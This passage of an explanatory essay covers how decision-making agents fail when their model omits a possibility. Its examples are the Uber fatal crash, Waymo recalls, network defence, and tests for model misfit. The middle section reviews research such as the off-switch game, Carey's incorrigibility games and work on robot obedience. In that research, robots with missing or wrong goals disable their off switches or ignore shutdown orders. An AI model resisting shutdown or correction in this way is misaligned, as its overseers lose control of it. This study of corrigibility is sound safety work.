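| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around is no longer possible, and a one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; the software sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No new class | The operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

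The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths it predicted for her crossed the car's path. The NTSB found that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The car would have had enough room to stop if the software had predicted the object's path correctly. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, travelling at 44.8 mph. A rough calculation using the software's braking limits gives a stopping distance of about 140 feet. But the software predicted that the object would continue along the next lane, so it did not brake. By the time it detected the danger, it could no longer avoid the collision within those limits.

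The emergency response then made matters worse. Uber had built in the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking after false alarms, and relied on the human operator to intervene during that second, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system did not apply it just to reduce the speed of impact.

The closed list was only one of several causes. The software had a class for unknown objects and used it repeatedly, but treated them as stationary. It also discarded evidence of the woman's movement whenever it changed her class. A POMDP would normally carry such evidence forward in its belief. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the revised software would have identified her correctly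 and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also criticised Uber for turning off the car's factory emergency braking without fully replacing it. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The program's wrong prediction led to a fatal collision partly because neither the operator nor an independent braking system was ready to stop the car.

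### Robotaxis and closed roads in 2026

Recent recalls of driverless taxis suggest that they still have trouble with unusual road situations. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that marked ramps as closed. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the software reportedly could not recognise freeway construction zones or ramp closures.

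If that description is accurate, the cars treated a closed road as open and drove on as they would on any other freeway. The public accounts don't establish why. The software may have had no category for this kind of closure, or it may have had one and failed to apply it. Only the first would be an unmodelled state. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on an update to detect construction zones. In November, Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that a recall over 11 entries into closed freeway lanes still had no final remedy.

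An earlier Waymo recall shows that software can recognise a hazard and still respond unsafely. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) explains that the software could recognise standing water and slow down, but still allowed cars to drive into it on faster roads. Adding "flooded road" to a list of states would not correct this error unless the designer also gave driving into deep water a large enough penalty.

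## What happens when the missing possibility is what a person wants?

Some proposals for safe AI treat a person's goal as the hidden state and the person's behaviour as the observation. A robot then works out what the person wants the way the agent in the tiger problem works out where the tiger is. The robot's designer has to list the goals the person might have, and can leave out the real one.

### The goal as a hidden state

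*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game, CIRL, between a human and a robot. Both players are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. The designer supplies a set of possible goals, Θ, and a prior probability for each goal θ in the set. The robot updates its belief about θ by watching what the human does. Because they share a reward, both have a reason to help the robot learn θ.

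Finding the best pair of policies for this game reduces to solving a POMDP. Each hidden state combines a state of the world with a goal, so 10 world states and 5 goals make 50 hidden states. To act optimally, the robot needs only the current state of the world and its belief over the goals in Θ. A goal outside Θ is therefore an unmodelled state, and its probability stays at zero whatever the human does.

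In one of their examples, the robot helps make office supplies. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If the robot's average estimate of θ is between about 0.44 and 0.56, it makes 50 of each, and otherwise it makes 90 of the item the human seems to prefer. No θ gives either item a negative value, so no goal in the set fits a human who already has too many of both, and the robot will make her at least 90 more items whatever she does.

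### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action but is unsure how much the human would value it. The robot can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, for a reward of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

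Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to the action being worth 10 and 0.2 to it being worth −30, and the human knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth 10 | If the action is worth −30 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the action and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than the next best choice because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

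Human error weakens the incentive to wait. If the human gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.6, still well above the 2 from acting. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth 10, acting is worth 9.6 and waiting at most 9.9, so an error rate of 3% is enough to make it act without asking. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because that makes it less useful.

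Their result assumes that the robot can learn about the goal only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work by Garber and colleagues, who found that private information can lead even an agent with the right goal to resist shutdown.

### Taking the true goal off the list

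Now suppose the action is really worth −30, but the designer left that possibility out. The robot considers only two goals, one that makes the action worth 10 (probability 0.8) and one that makes it worth 2 (probability 0.2), so it expects a reward of 8.4 from acting. Waiting for a human who never errs is also worth 8.4, since she would allow the action under either goal. If she might stop it by mistake, waiting is worth less, so the robot acts without asking.

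If she then orders it to stop, its reaction depends on how it models human error:

- If it assumes she never errs, the order has a predictive probability of zero and the belief update fails, as it did after the bark.
- If it assumes she errs equally often under both goals, the error rate cancels and the belief doesn't change.
- If it assumes that she errs less often when more is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do, the order counts as evidence for the goal that makes the action worth 2. With their formula and a moderate level of noise, the probability of that goal rises from 0.2 to 0.998.

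In the last case, the robot has learned from the correction and become almost certain of a false goal. That goal still favours the action, so the robot carries on.

Carey (2017) built small games to make this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In this literature, a corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In Carey's games, the robot chooses between a safe task worth 1 and a risky task worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky task is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, so the robot values the risky task at 2 or 54.

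A robot with this error prefers the risky task whichever value of θ it believes in. Carey adds a button that lets the robot shut down partway through for a reward of 0, but a robot that expects 2 or 54 from continuing has no reason to obey an order to shut down. The order also doesn't change the robot's belief about θ. Carey's robot assumes that the human gives the best order at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Shutting down isn't best under either value of θ, so the order is equally improbable under both.

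θ takes the harmful value in 5% of games, and the faulty robot loses 50 each time, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game earns more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives. Carey chose a sign error for simplicity and argues that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. The earlier guarantees require the robot to have a correct belief about θ, but people most need a shutdown button when something in the robot's program is wrong.

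### Obedience when features are missing

Designers usually define goals as sets of weights on features, such as speed or distance from a table, rather than listing each goal separately. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when the features are wrong. They consider some disobedience desirable because, if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model can serve them better by inferring what they want than by following every order.

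That advantage can disappear when features are missing. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 relevant features, a robot missing some of those features disobeyed too often, and could earn less than a robot that followed every order. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still ended up with the full benefit of acting on its own judgement. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

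Their explanation starts from orders that no weights can justify. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. The third action is best if the sum of the weights is positive, and the first is best if it is negative, so the middle action is never the single best choice. A human might want the middle action because of a feature missing from the list, but a robot that maximises its estimate of her reward would refuse.

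Orders like this can also warn that the robot's model may be missing something. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders. For each one, it estimated the weights from that order alone and checked whether they would lead it to choose the same action. If too many orders failed the check, the robot obeyed all later ones. In simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

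Carey points out that the test depends on the rest of the model being correct. Suppose the robot's program treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human keeps ordering the good one, and the robot passes the test because it predicts every order correctly. But it always carries out the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders permanently and still pass the test.

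### Measuring whether any listed goal fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot estimate how well any goal on its list explains what a person does. In their model, the probability of a person's input is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the goal θ. At β = 0, every input is equally probable, and as β increases, the person is expected to follow the goal more closely. Most earlier methods fix β in advance, but this robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence.

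The belief moves towards a goal with a high β if that goal explains the input well, and towards low values of β for every goal if none does. Near β = 0, all goals predict the input almost equally well, so the robot learns little about which is correct. Bobu and colleagues compare the problem to detecting misspecification in the state space of a POMDP.

They first asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

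| What participants tried to show | Feature on the list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal with high confidence, in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every goal |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | In some demonstrations, high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop |
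| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right goal from all 12 together |

In the third row, some participants happened to keep the cup away from both the laptop and their bodies, so a false goal explained their movements well. This resembles the case where two tigers produce two growls from the same side. Demonstrations that passed close to the laptop lowered the robot's confidence again, so the robot needed varied demonstrations to detect the missing feature.

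A second group of 12 people each pushed the arm once to correct its movement. The robot compared the force of the push with the smallest force that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. If the push was much stronger than that minimum, the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot's confidence was significantly higher when the push was meant to change a listed feature (p = 0.0017).

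A third group of 12 participants then corrected the arm while it was learning. The arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the feature that needed correcting was missing from its list. Each participant worked with one robot that learned from every push and another that learned less when its confidence was low. The second robot's movements were significantly closer to the target when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two robots did about equally well when it was on the list.

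Participants also reported less unintended learning with the second robot, but no significant difference in how well it completed the task or understood them. The method reduces false learning but cannot teach the robot a feature it lacks. It also cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of the person, because an unusual goal and an unusual way of moving can both make the input look random.

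Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could either stop and ask or discard the correction and continue. Discarding it is reasonable if the push was accidental, but dangerous if the person meant "stop". The robot that Milli and colleagues propose would instead obey the correction.

### Replies to the objection

One response is to add more goals to the list. Earlier experiments with assistance games, a more general name for games like CIRL, used about ten goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant for the building game Minecraft that works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This makes an omission less likely, but the goals still come from a distribution fixed in advance. Carey argues that covering everything that could matter is computationally intractable. Bobu and colleagues add that a larger set makes omissions harder to detect, because some false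 goal will usually fit a small amount of evidence. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that if some human values cannot be compared on a single scale, there is no true reward function to add to the list.

Another reply is to have the robot allow for human error, but Carey's robot already does so and still resists shutdown. Expecting errors keeps the belief update from failing, but it also lets the robot treat a valid order as a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. The analysis assumes that human and robot know the same prior, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

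The robot's model of how a person behaves can lead it to make errors even when her true goal is on its list. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. The shape she wants has only one good next move, which is also one of two good moves for the other shape. If the robot assumes that she acts as though she were alone, seeing this move only doubles its odds for the right shape. A robot that starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build it whatever she does.

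Lazarski and Fisac propose that the robot instead treat her moves as deliberate signals. They argue that this makes the robot easier to correct even if the assumption is inaccurate. Their analysis leaves out moves that are very unlikely under every listed goal, because a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and not act.

A hard override does not rely on the robot's interpretation. Carey programs the robot to obey every shutdown order, so the human can order the safe task first and shutdown second. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a route avoids the place where the button works, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutdown makes even a working robot shut down. A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly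 raises that total.

Carey wants a small, separately verified shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to remove. He thinks CIRL could accommodate one but does not construct it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, replacing a full account of human values with a small set of safety values, so the designer has less to list. The robot must still recognise a shutdown order, and these values would also fail if its model treated that order as a different one.

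## Do learning the probabilities or planning for the worst case repair the model?

A designer who doubts the probabilities in a POMDP can let the agent learn them from experience, or have it plan for the worst values they might take. Both remedies change the probabilities but keep the same states and observations. They suit a problem like rain on the roof, which only makes the tiger harder to hear. With a second tiger, the result depends on which probabilities the designer allowed to vary.

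### Learning by counting

If an agent could see the states, it could learn the tables by counting. If it listened 20 times and heard the growl on the correct side 17 times, it would estimate the accuracy of its hearing as 17/20 = 0.85. Larger counts make the estimate firmer, because one more growl changes 170/200 much less than 17/20. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) represents this uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which uses the counts to assign a probability to every possible set of values for a row in a table.

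In a POMDP, the agent doesn't see the state, so it doesn't know which count to raise. The Bayes-adaptive POMDP therefore makes the counts part of the hidden state, as *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) explains. The agent's belief then covers pairs of a state and a full set of counts.

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem starts with counts of 17 correct growls and 3 wrong ones, then hears a growl from the left. The counts become 18 and 3 if the tiger is on the left, or 17 and 4 if it is on the right. The agent gives the first case a probability of 0.85 and the second 0.15. Another growl from the left has a probability of 18/21 in the first case and 4/21 in the second, so hearing one raises its belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.96. An agent with a fixed table would reach 0.97.

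The enlarged problem is still a POMDP, so its solution also accounts for what the agent can learn about its own hearing by listening again. However, *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) points out that this POMDP has infinitely many states, because there are infinitely many possible counts. Ross and colleagues found a finite approximation with a bounded loss of quality in 2011, but even that is intractable, so planners rely on sampling. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) describes a version of POMCP in which each simulation draws a state and a set of counts, then updates the counts as it goes. The tiger still has only two possible locations, since only the counts are unlimited. Models with an unbounded number of situations are a separate family.

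Counting can correct the probability of a sound that the designer listed but wrongly thought rare. If barks start with a small positive count and turn out to be common, their count grows. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines one counter for each combination of listed action, state and observation, so a bark missing from the list has no counter.

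### Where learning settles when every candidate is wrong

When the true model is among the candidates, Bayesian learning normally converges on it, or on candidates that predict the same observations. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect* (1966) deals with the case where it is not. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution P, and candidate model θ predicts the distribution Q_θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q_θ is:

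D(P ‖ Q_θ) = Σ P(o) ln [P(o) / Q_θ(o)]

This divergence is the average amount, in nats per observation, by which the true log probability exceeds the candidate's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if the candidate rules out something that happens. Berk proved that, under regularity conditions, the agent's belief concentrates on the candidates with the smallest divergence.

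This happens because small differences add up. After n observations, the log of the ratio between the probabilities that two candidates give to the data is about n times the difference in their divergences. Suppose rain has lowered the accuracy of listening to 0.65, and the agent knows which side the tiger is on but considers only 0.85 and 0.55 as possible accuracies. The divergence is 0.122 for 0.85 and 0.021 for 0.55. After 100 growls, the evidence typically favours 0.55 by about 26,000 to 1, so the agent is almost certain of a wrong value.

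Berk's theorem assumes independent observations, but a POMDP's hidden state links each observation to earlier ones. Douc and Moulines (2012) studied the same question for hidden Markov models, whose observations are linked in the same way. They found that as the sequence of observations grows, the maximum likelihood estimate, the setting that makes the data most probable, approaches the settings with the smallest divergence per observation.

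In both results, "closest" refers only to how well a model predicts observations. The formula doesn't include the rewards or the true hidden state, so planning with the best-fitting model can still lead to a disastrous action.

### A learned accuracy of 0.5

Suppose there is a tiger behind each door, the two growl equally often, and the agent learns the accuracy of its hearing from growls alone. It hears two growls in a row from the same side half the time. If there were only one tiger, as its model assumes, and it heard correctly with probability p, this would happen with probability p² + (1 − p)². That probability is 0.745 when p is 0.85 and 0.5 only when p is 0.5, so the agent's estimate of p settles on 0.5.

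At that accuracy, growls carry no information about the tiger's location, so the belief stays at 0.5 for each side and the agent keeps listening. This is the right behaviour with two tigers, but the agent does it because it has concluded that its hearing is useless.

The agent also loses many points while it learns. Suppose it considers only the accuracies 0.85 and 0.5, and starts out 99% sure of 0.85. By a rough calculation, it opens about a dozen doors, losing 100 points each time, before it has enough evidence to stop.

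The false reason leads to mistakes elsewhere. In the empty room described earlier, the agent also learns an accuracy of 0.5, so it never collects the reward behind either door. An agent that could buy a better microphone might do so, but it would learn nothing more from it.

Even the safe behaviour depends on the two tigers growling equally often. If the left one makes 60% of the growls, the agent hears 57% of them from the left. Over one long round, an agent that rules out accuracies below 0.5 concludes that its accuracy is 0.57 and that the tiger is on the left. At that accuracy, it must hear 13 more growls from the left than from the right to be 97% sure, which takes about 90 listens. It then opens the right-hand door, where the other tiger is, and loses 100.

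Letting the agent learn more of the model can remove the protection too. If it also learns the transition function, it can explain evenly divided growls perfectly in another way, with good hearing and a tiger that changes sides at random between growls. Suppose the agent settles on this explanation with an accuracy of 0.95. A single growl then makes it 95% sure where the tiger is at that moment, and opening the other door at once has an expected reward of 4.5. It would open a door after every growl and find a tiger each time. The divergence is zero for both explanations, so listening can never distinguish them, and the result depends on the counts the agent started with.

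### When actions shape the data

So far the agent's policy has not affected which accuracy fits best, but in other problems an agent's actions determine what it can learn. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) give the example of a firm that sets high prices and so sees demand only at high prices. They warn that combining such data with a wrong model can produce surprising behaviour in the long run.

This process can settle at what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced and later extended to Markov decision processes. There, the agent's policy is the best one according to the models it believes in, and those are the candidate models that diverge least from the data this policy generates. The agent therefore has no reason to change its policy or, given its data, to prefer another candidate model. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning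 Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) studies how to find such equilibria in problems without a fixed end.

The agent that has learned an accuracy of 0.5 is at one of these points. Listening forever is the best policy if its hearing is useless, and everything it hears while listening is consistent with that. If the designer now adds rewards to the observations, a run of penalties for opening doors would be strong evidence against the single-tiger model, since in that model even a random choice is safe half the time. But the agent no longer opens doors, so it never collects this evidence.

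### Learning during a network intrusion

*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to defending a network of 64 servers. The hidden state is the number of servers an attacker has compromised. The defender sees only a weighted sum of security alerts, and at each step either keeps the servers running or recovers them, which interrupts service. The attacker also plans ahead, so the problem is a game as well as a POMDP.

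The defender keeps a list of conjectures about the unknown parts of the game and a probability for each. At every step, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, samples one conjecture from them, and plans a few steps ahead as if that conjecture were true. Hammar and colleagues estimated how often alerts occur from about 100,000 measurements of a digital copy of the network, then tested the method in simulation.

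| What the defender did not know | Values on its list | True value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many steps ahead the attacker plans | 1 and 2 | 1 | Settled on the true value after 5 steps |
| Number of clients using the network | 9 and 12 | 12 | Settled on the true value after 18 steps |
| Number of clients, changing at every step | Several | Changing | Did not settle |
| Probability that an attack on a server succeeds | 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05 | 1 | Settled on the listed values that fit best |

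Only the last row tests a true value that is missing from the list, and the result agrees with Berk's theorem. Hammar and colleagues prove a similar result for their game when the unknown values stay constant. They also show that if the players' policies and beliefs converge, the limit is a variant of the Berk–Nash equilibrium, but their result does not guarantee convergence.

The missing value in this test is a mild omission, because a defender that believes attacks succeed 80% of the time will often act much like one that knows they always succeed. In the tests on the attacker's planning and the number of clients, the defender's costs rose with the distance between its conjecture and the truth. An unlisted kind of attack may not resemble anything on the list. Hammar and colleagues open with the example of the 2017 NotPetya malware, which security researchers first took for a version of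 the Petya ransomware. Many organisations therefore responded as they would to ransomware, although NotPetya's purpose was destruction.

The method takes longer to converge when it has more candidates to search. It took 6.7 minutes with two candidates for the attacker's planning depth and 137 minutes with eight. Combining four of these candidates with 192 settings of the game's other parameters took 195 minutes. Fictitious play, an established method for learning in games, took about 4,800 minutes to come close to converging, but Hammar and colleagues caution that the methods are designed to find different solutions and make different assumptions.

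They also ran the defender on the digital copy itself, against the intrusion prevention software Snort. Halfway through, the share of high-priority alerts rose from 30% to 80% for the attacker and from 5% to 30% for ordinary clients. The defender adapted, and was among the best of the three systems compared at both blocking the attacker and letting clients through. However, both alert patterns were among its conjectures from the start. The proof also assumes that every observation that can occur has a positive probability under some conjecture, so it doesn't cover observations that all the conjectures rule out.

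*Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that starts from a model somebody keeps up to date. The system treats each server as either safe or compromised and decides which ones to restart. It computes a base policy in advance, then improves on it while running by simulating several steps ahead with the current model. When the model changes, the system can adapt within seconds, whereas methods based on deep reinforcement learning need extensive retraining.

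The speed applies only once the new model exists. After a significant change, such as the discovery of a new vulnerability, the system's operators have to notice the change and then identify the model again. Hammar and colleagues note that a new service or network link is often easy to add to the model, while a subtler shift in alerts may require new statistics. *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification through Bayesian Learning* (Hammar and Li, 2025) has since applied Bayesian learning to incident response with a wrong model.

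### Planning for the worst value in a range

A robust POMDP replaces single probabilities with ranges. The designer might say the accuracy of listening is between 0.75 and 0.95. The planner then evaluates each policy using the values in the range that give that policy its worst result, and picks the policy whose worst result is best.

In the tiger problem, every rule of the form "open at a lead of n" does worst when the accuracy is 0.75, so the planner looks for the best rule at that accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best rule is to open at a lead of three. The table gives the expected total discounted reward over an endless series of rounds.

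| Rule | One tiger, accuracy 0.85 | One tiger, accuracy 0.75 | Two tigers in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at a lead of two | 19.4 | −20.0 | −392 |
| Open at a lead of three | 16.3 | −0.5 | −198 |
| Never open a door | −20.0 | −20.0 | −20 |

The cautious rule loses about 3 points if the accuracy is 0.85 and gains almost 20 if it is 0.75, so it is a good choice when the sensor's quality is in doubt.

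With two tigers, a lead of three takes nine listens on average, instead of the four needed for the smaller lead. Waiting for the larger lead halves the total loss, but only because the agent opens fewer doors in the same amount of time. The planner calculated that the total could not average less than −0.5, but the calculation covered only worlds with a single tiger. With two tigers in every round, the average total is −198.

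Suppose the designer widens the range of accuracies until it includes 0.5. At that accuracy, growls follow the same pattern as they do with two tigers, and the best worst-case policy is never to open a door. The agent avoids both tigers from the first round, but it also gives up everything it could have earned in ordinary rounds, since it never learns that its hearing is good.

### How much drift can a policy tolerate?

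A designer often has a policy but no reliable range for the probabilities. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) therefore start from the policy and the lowest total reward the designer will accept, and calculate how far the observation function can change before the policy might fall short of that reward. They call this the policy observation robustness problem. Their motivating cases include a NASA lunar rover whose sensors may degrade and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

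Their method allows every entry in the observation function to change by up to δ and finds the lowest total reward the policy could then receive. Increasing δ never raises this minimum, so the program can use bisection to search for the largest δ at which the policy passes. It tests a value of δ, then tries a larger one if the policy passes or a smaller one if it fails.

With 0 as the lowest acceptable total, the rule that opens at a lead of two fails at δ = 0.1, because the accuracy could fall to 0.75 and the total would be −20. The rule passes at δ = 0.05 and fails again at 0.075. The search ends near 0.054, so the accuracy can fall to about 0.796. Waiting for a lead of three raises the limit to about 0.098, almost double the drift the agent can tolerate with a lead of two.

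Kraske and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. In "sticky" drift, the altered probabilities depend only on the state and action and stay fixed. In "non-sticky" drift, they can also depend on earlier events, so they can change from step to step. Non-sticky drift is more general but easier to compute. Its running time grows polynomially with problem size, compared with at most exponentially for sticky drift. In experiments, implementations that approximate the policy's value handled problems with tens of thousands of states. The paper also presents case studies from robotics, medicine and operations research.

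The method analyses finite-state controllers, which are policies with a fixed number of memory settings and a rule for moving between them. The counter that tracks the lead in growls is a simple example. Such a controller has no rule for an observation that the original model excludes at that point, so the analysis does not cover a bark, whatever the value of δ.

The limit on δ also does not show whether drift has occurred. Two tigers change the growls as much as a fall in accuracy from 0.85 to 0.5 would, which is far beyond either limit. An operator could discover this by measuring the growls, but the agent would need a separate test. The measurement would not reveal the cause, since the empty room produces the same growls.

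### Preparing for a set of models

Some kinds of uncertainty do not fit into ranges. For example, a robot may know that a rock blocks one of several squares but not which one. A multi-environment POMDP describes this with a finite set of POMDPs that share the same states, actions and observations but have different tables. The agent has to act without being told which POMDP it is in.

Hidden-model POMDPs follow the same idea. In Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Maris Galesloot describes a method that he and his colleagues developed for them. The method finds the model in the set on which the current controller does worst, improves the controller for that model, and repeats. It can handle sets of more than a hundred thousand models by exploiting what they have in common.

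Galesloot reports that the resulting controllers were more robust to variation than several standard POMDP methods, and also performed better in environments outside the training set. For the robot and the rock, a controller with only two memory settings was close to optimal. The result for unseen environments suggests that preparing for many variations can help with one that nobody listed. But the tests used simulated worlds with discrete states, and Galesloot describes the benefit as robustness to minor variations of the model.

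Models in the set can also have different reward functions, so the set can include two tigers without adding a state. The designer adds a POMDP in which growls come equally from both sides and opening either door gives −100. With this model in the set, no policy can guarantee more than −20, and the worst-case planner never opens a door. This is true even if two tigers are very rare, because the method uses no probabilities for the models. Including the model avoids the average of −104 that the agent would otherwise get in each round with two tigers, but the agent also forgoes all the reward it could earn in the other rounds.

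### Tracking which part of the world has changed

An agent that gives each possible change a probability can avoid that choice between extremes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) divides the state into variables, records which variables influence which, and represents a change as an intervention on one or more of them. When a delivery rover moves to a new region, for example, one intervention might alter friction and another visibility.

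The agent keeps a joint belief over the state and the possible changes, and updates it with each observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, over a fixed number of steps, the best achievable reward is still a piecewise linear and convex function of this joint belief. Many exact and approximate POMDP planners depend on this property, so they can still be used. The paper is theoretical, with no experiments in its main text.

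Different changes can also have the same effect. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that starts landing heads 75% of the time. Somebody may have turned half the tails into heads, or turned all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Nobody can tell from the results of the tosses which change was made.

The agent can also identify a change only if the designer proposed it. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem considers only dry weather, with an accuracy of 0.85, and rain, with an accuracy of 0.65, and thinks them equally likely. Two tigers then produce 11 growls from the left and 9 from the right. This sequence is about 134 times as probable in rain as in dry weather, so the agent becomes 99% sure that it is raining. It then waits for a lead of five, as it should in rain, and opens a tiger's door.

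The interventions in this framework can give a variable any distribution over its existing values, but they cannot add a value. If the tiger's position can only be "left" or "right", no intervention can set it to "both". The designer would have to add that value beforehand.

Suppose the designer does so and gives two tigers a probability of 2% at the start of each round, with the accuracy fixed at 0.85. If the agent hears 11 growls from the left and 9 from the right, the probability of two tigers rises to 85%, and the agent has good reason not to open either door. But if the first two growls come from the same side, as they do in half of all rounds with two tigers, the probability falls to 1.4%. Opening the opposite door then has an expected reward of about 5, so the agent opens it.

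## How can an agent notice that its model no longer fits?

Every belief update divides by the predictive probability of the observation and then discards it. This probability is the only number in the update that measures how well the model as a whole predicted the observation, so an agent can start checking its model by recording this probability. It is usually expressed as surprise, which is its negative natural logarithm, measured in nats. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, one with probability 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9 nats, and one that the model treats as impossible has infinite surprise.

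Surprises add up over time. The sequence of 11 growls from the left and 9 from the right leads to the same belief as two growls from the left, but its total surprise is 19.5 nats. Twenty growls from a single tiger would produce a total of about 9.1 nats on average.

### Why one improbable observation proves little

Surprise can be high just because the model allows many different observations. If a laser range finder has 1.5 million equally likely readings, each has a surprise of 14.2 nats, even when the model is perfect. A test therefore has to compare the surprise with its average under the model, which the agent can calculate from its current belief before the observation arrives.

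De los Riscos and Corbacho (2024), in *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables*, also divide the difference by the standard deviation of the surprise under the model. They developed this measure for a simulated robot that meets a fence for the first time and can see its target through the gaps but cannot get through. For the 20 growls together, the difference is about 3.7 standard deviations, which would be very unusual if there were only one tiger.

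Individual growls are much weaker evidence. After one growl from the left, the model predicts that the next will come from the left with probability 0.745 and from the right with probability 0.255. A growl from the right has a surprise of 1.37 nats, compared with an average of 0.57, but this happens about a quarter of the time even when the model is correct. An agent that raised an alarm each time would raise too many false alarms for them to be useful.

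### A running test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, collects weak evidence until there is enough to act on. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give a general form that works with any measure of misfit. With surprise as the measure, the agent does the following at each step:

1. Calculate the predictive probability of every listed observation from the current belief, and use these to calculate the expected surprise.
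2. Receive the real observation and calculate its surprise.
3. Subtract the expected surprise and a small allowance k, and add the result to a running score g.
4. If g is below zero, set it to zero.
5. If g has reached the threshold h, raise an alarm. Otherwise, update the belief and continue.

As a formula, steps 3 and 4 are:

g_new = max(0, g_old + surprise − expected surprise − k)

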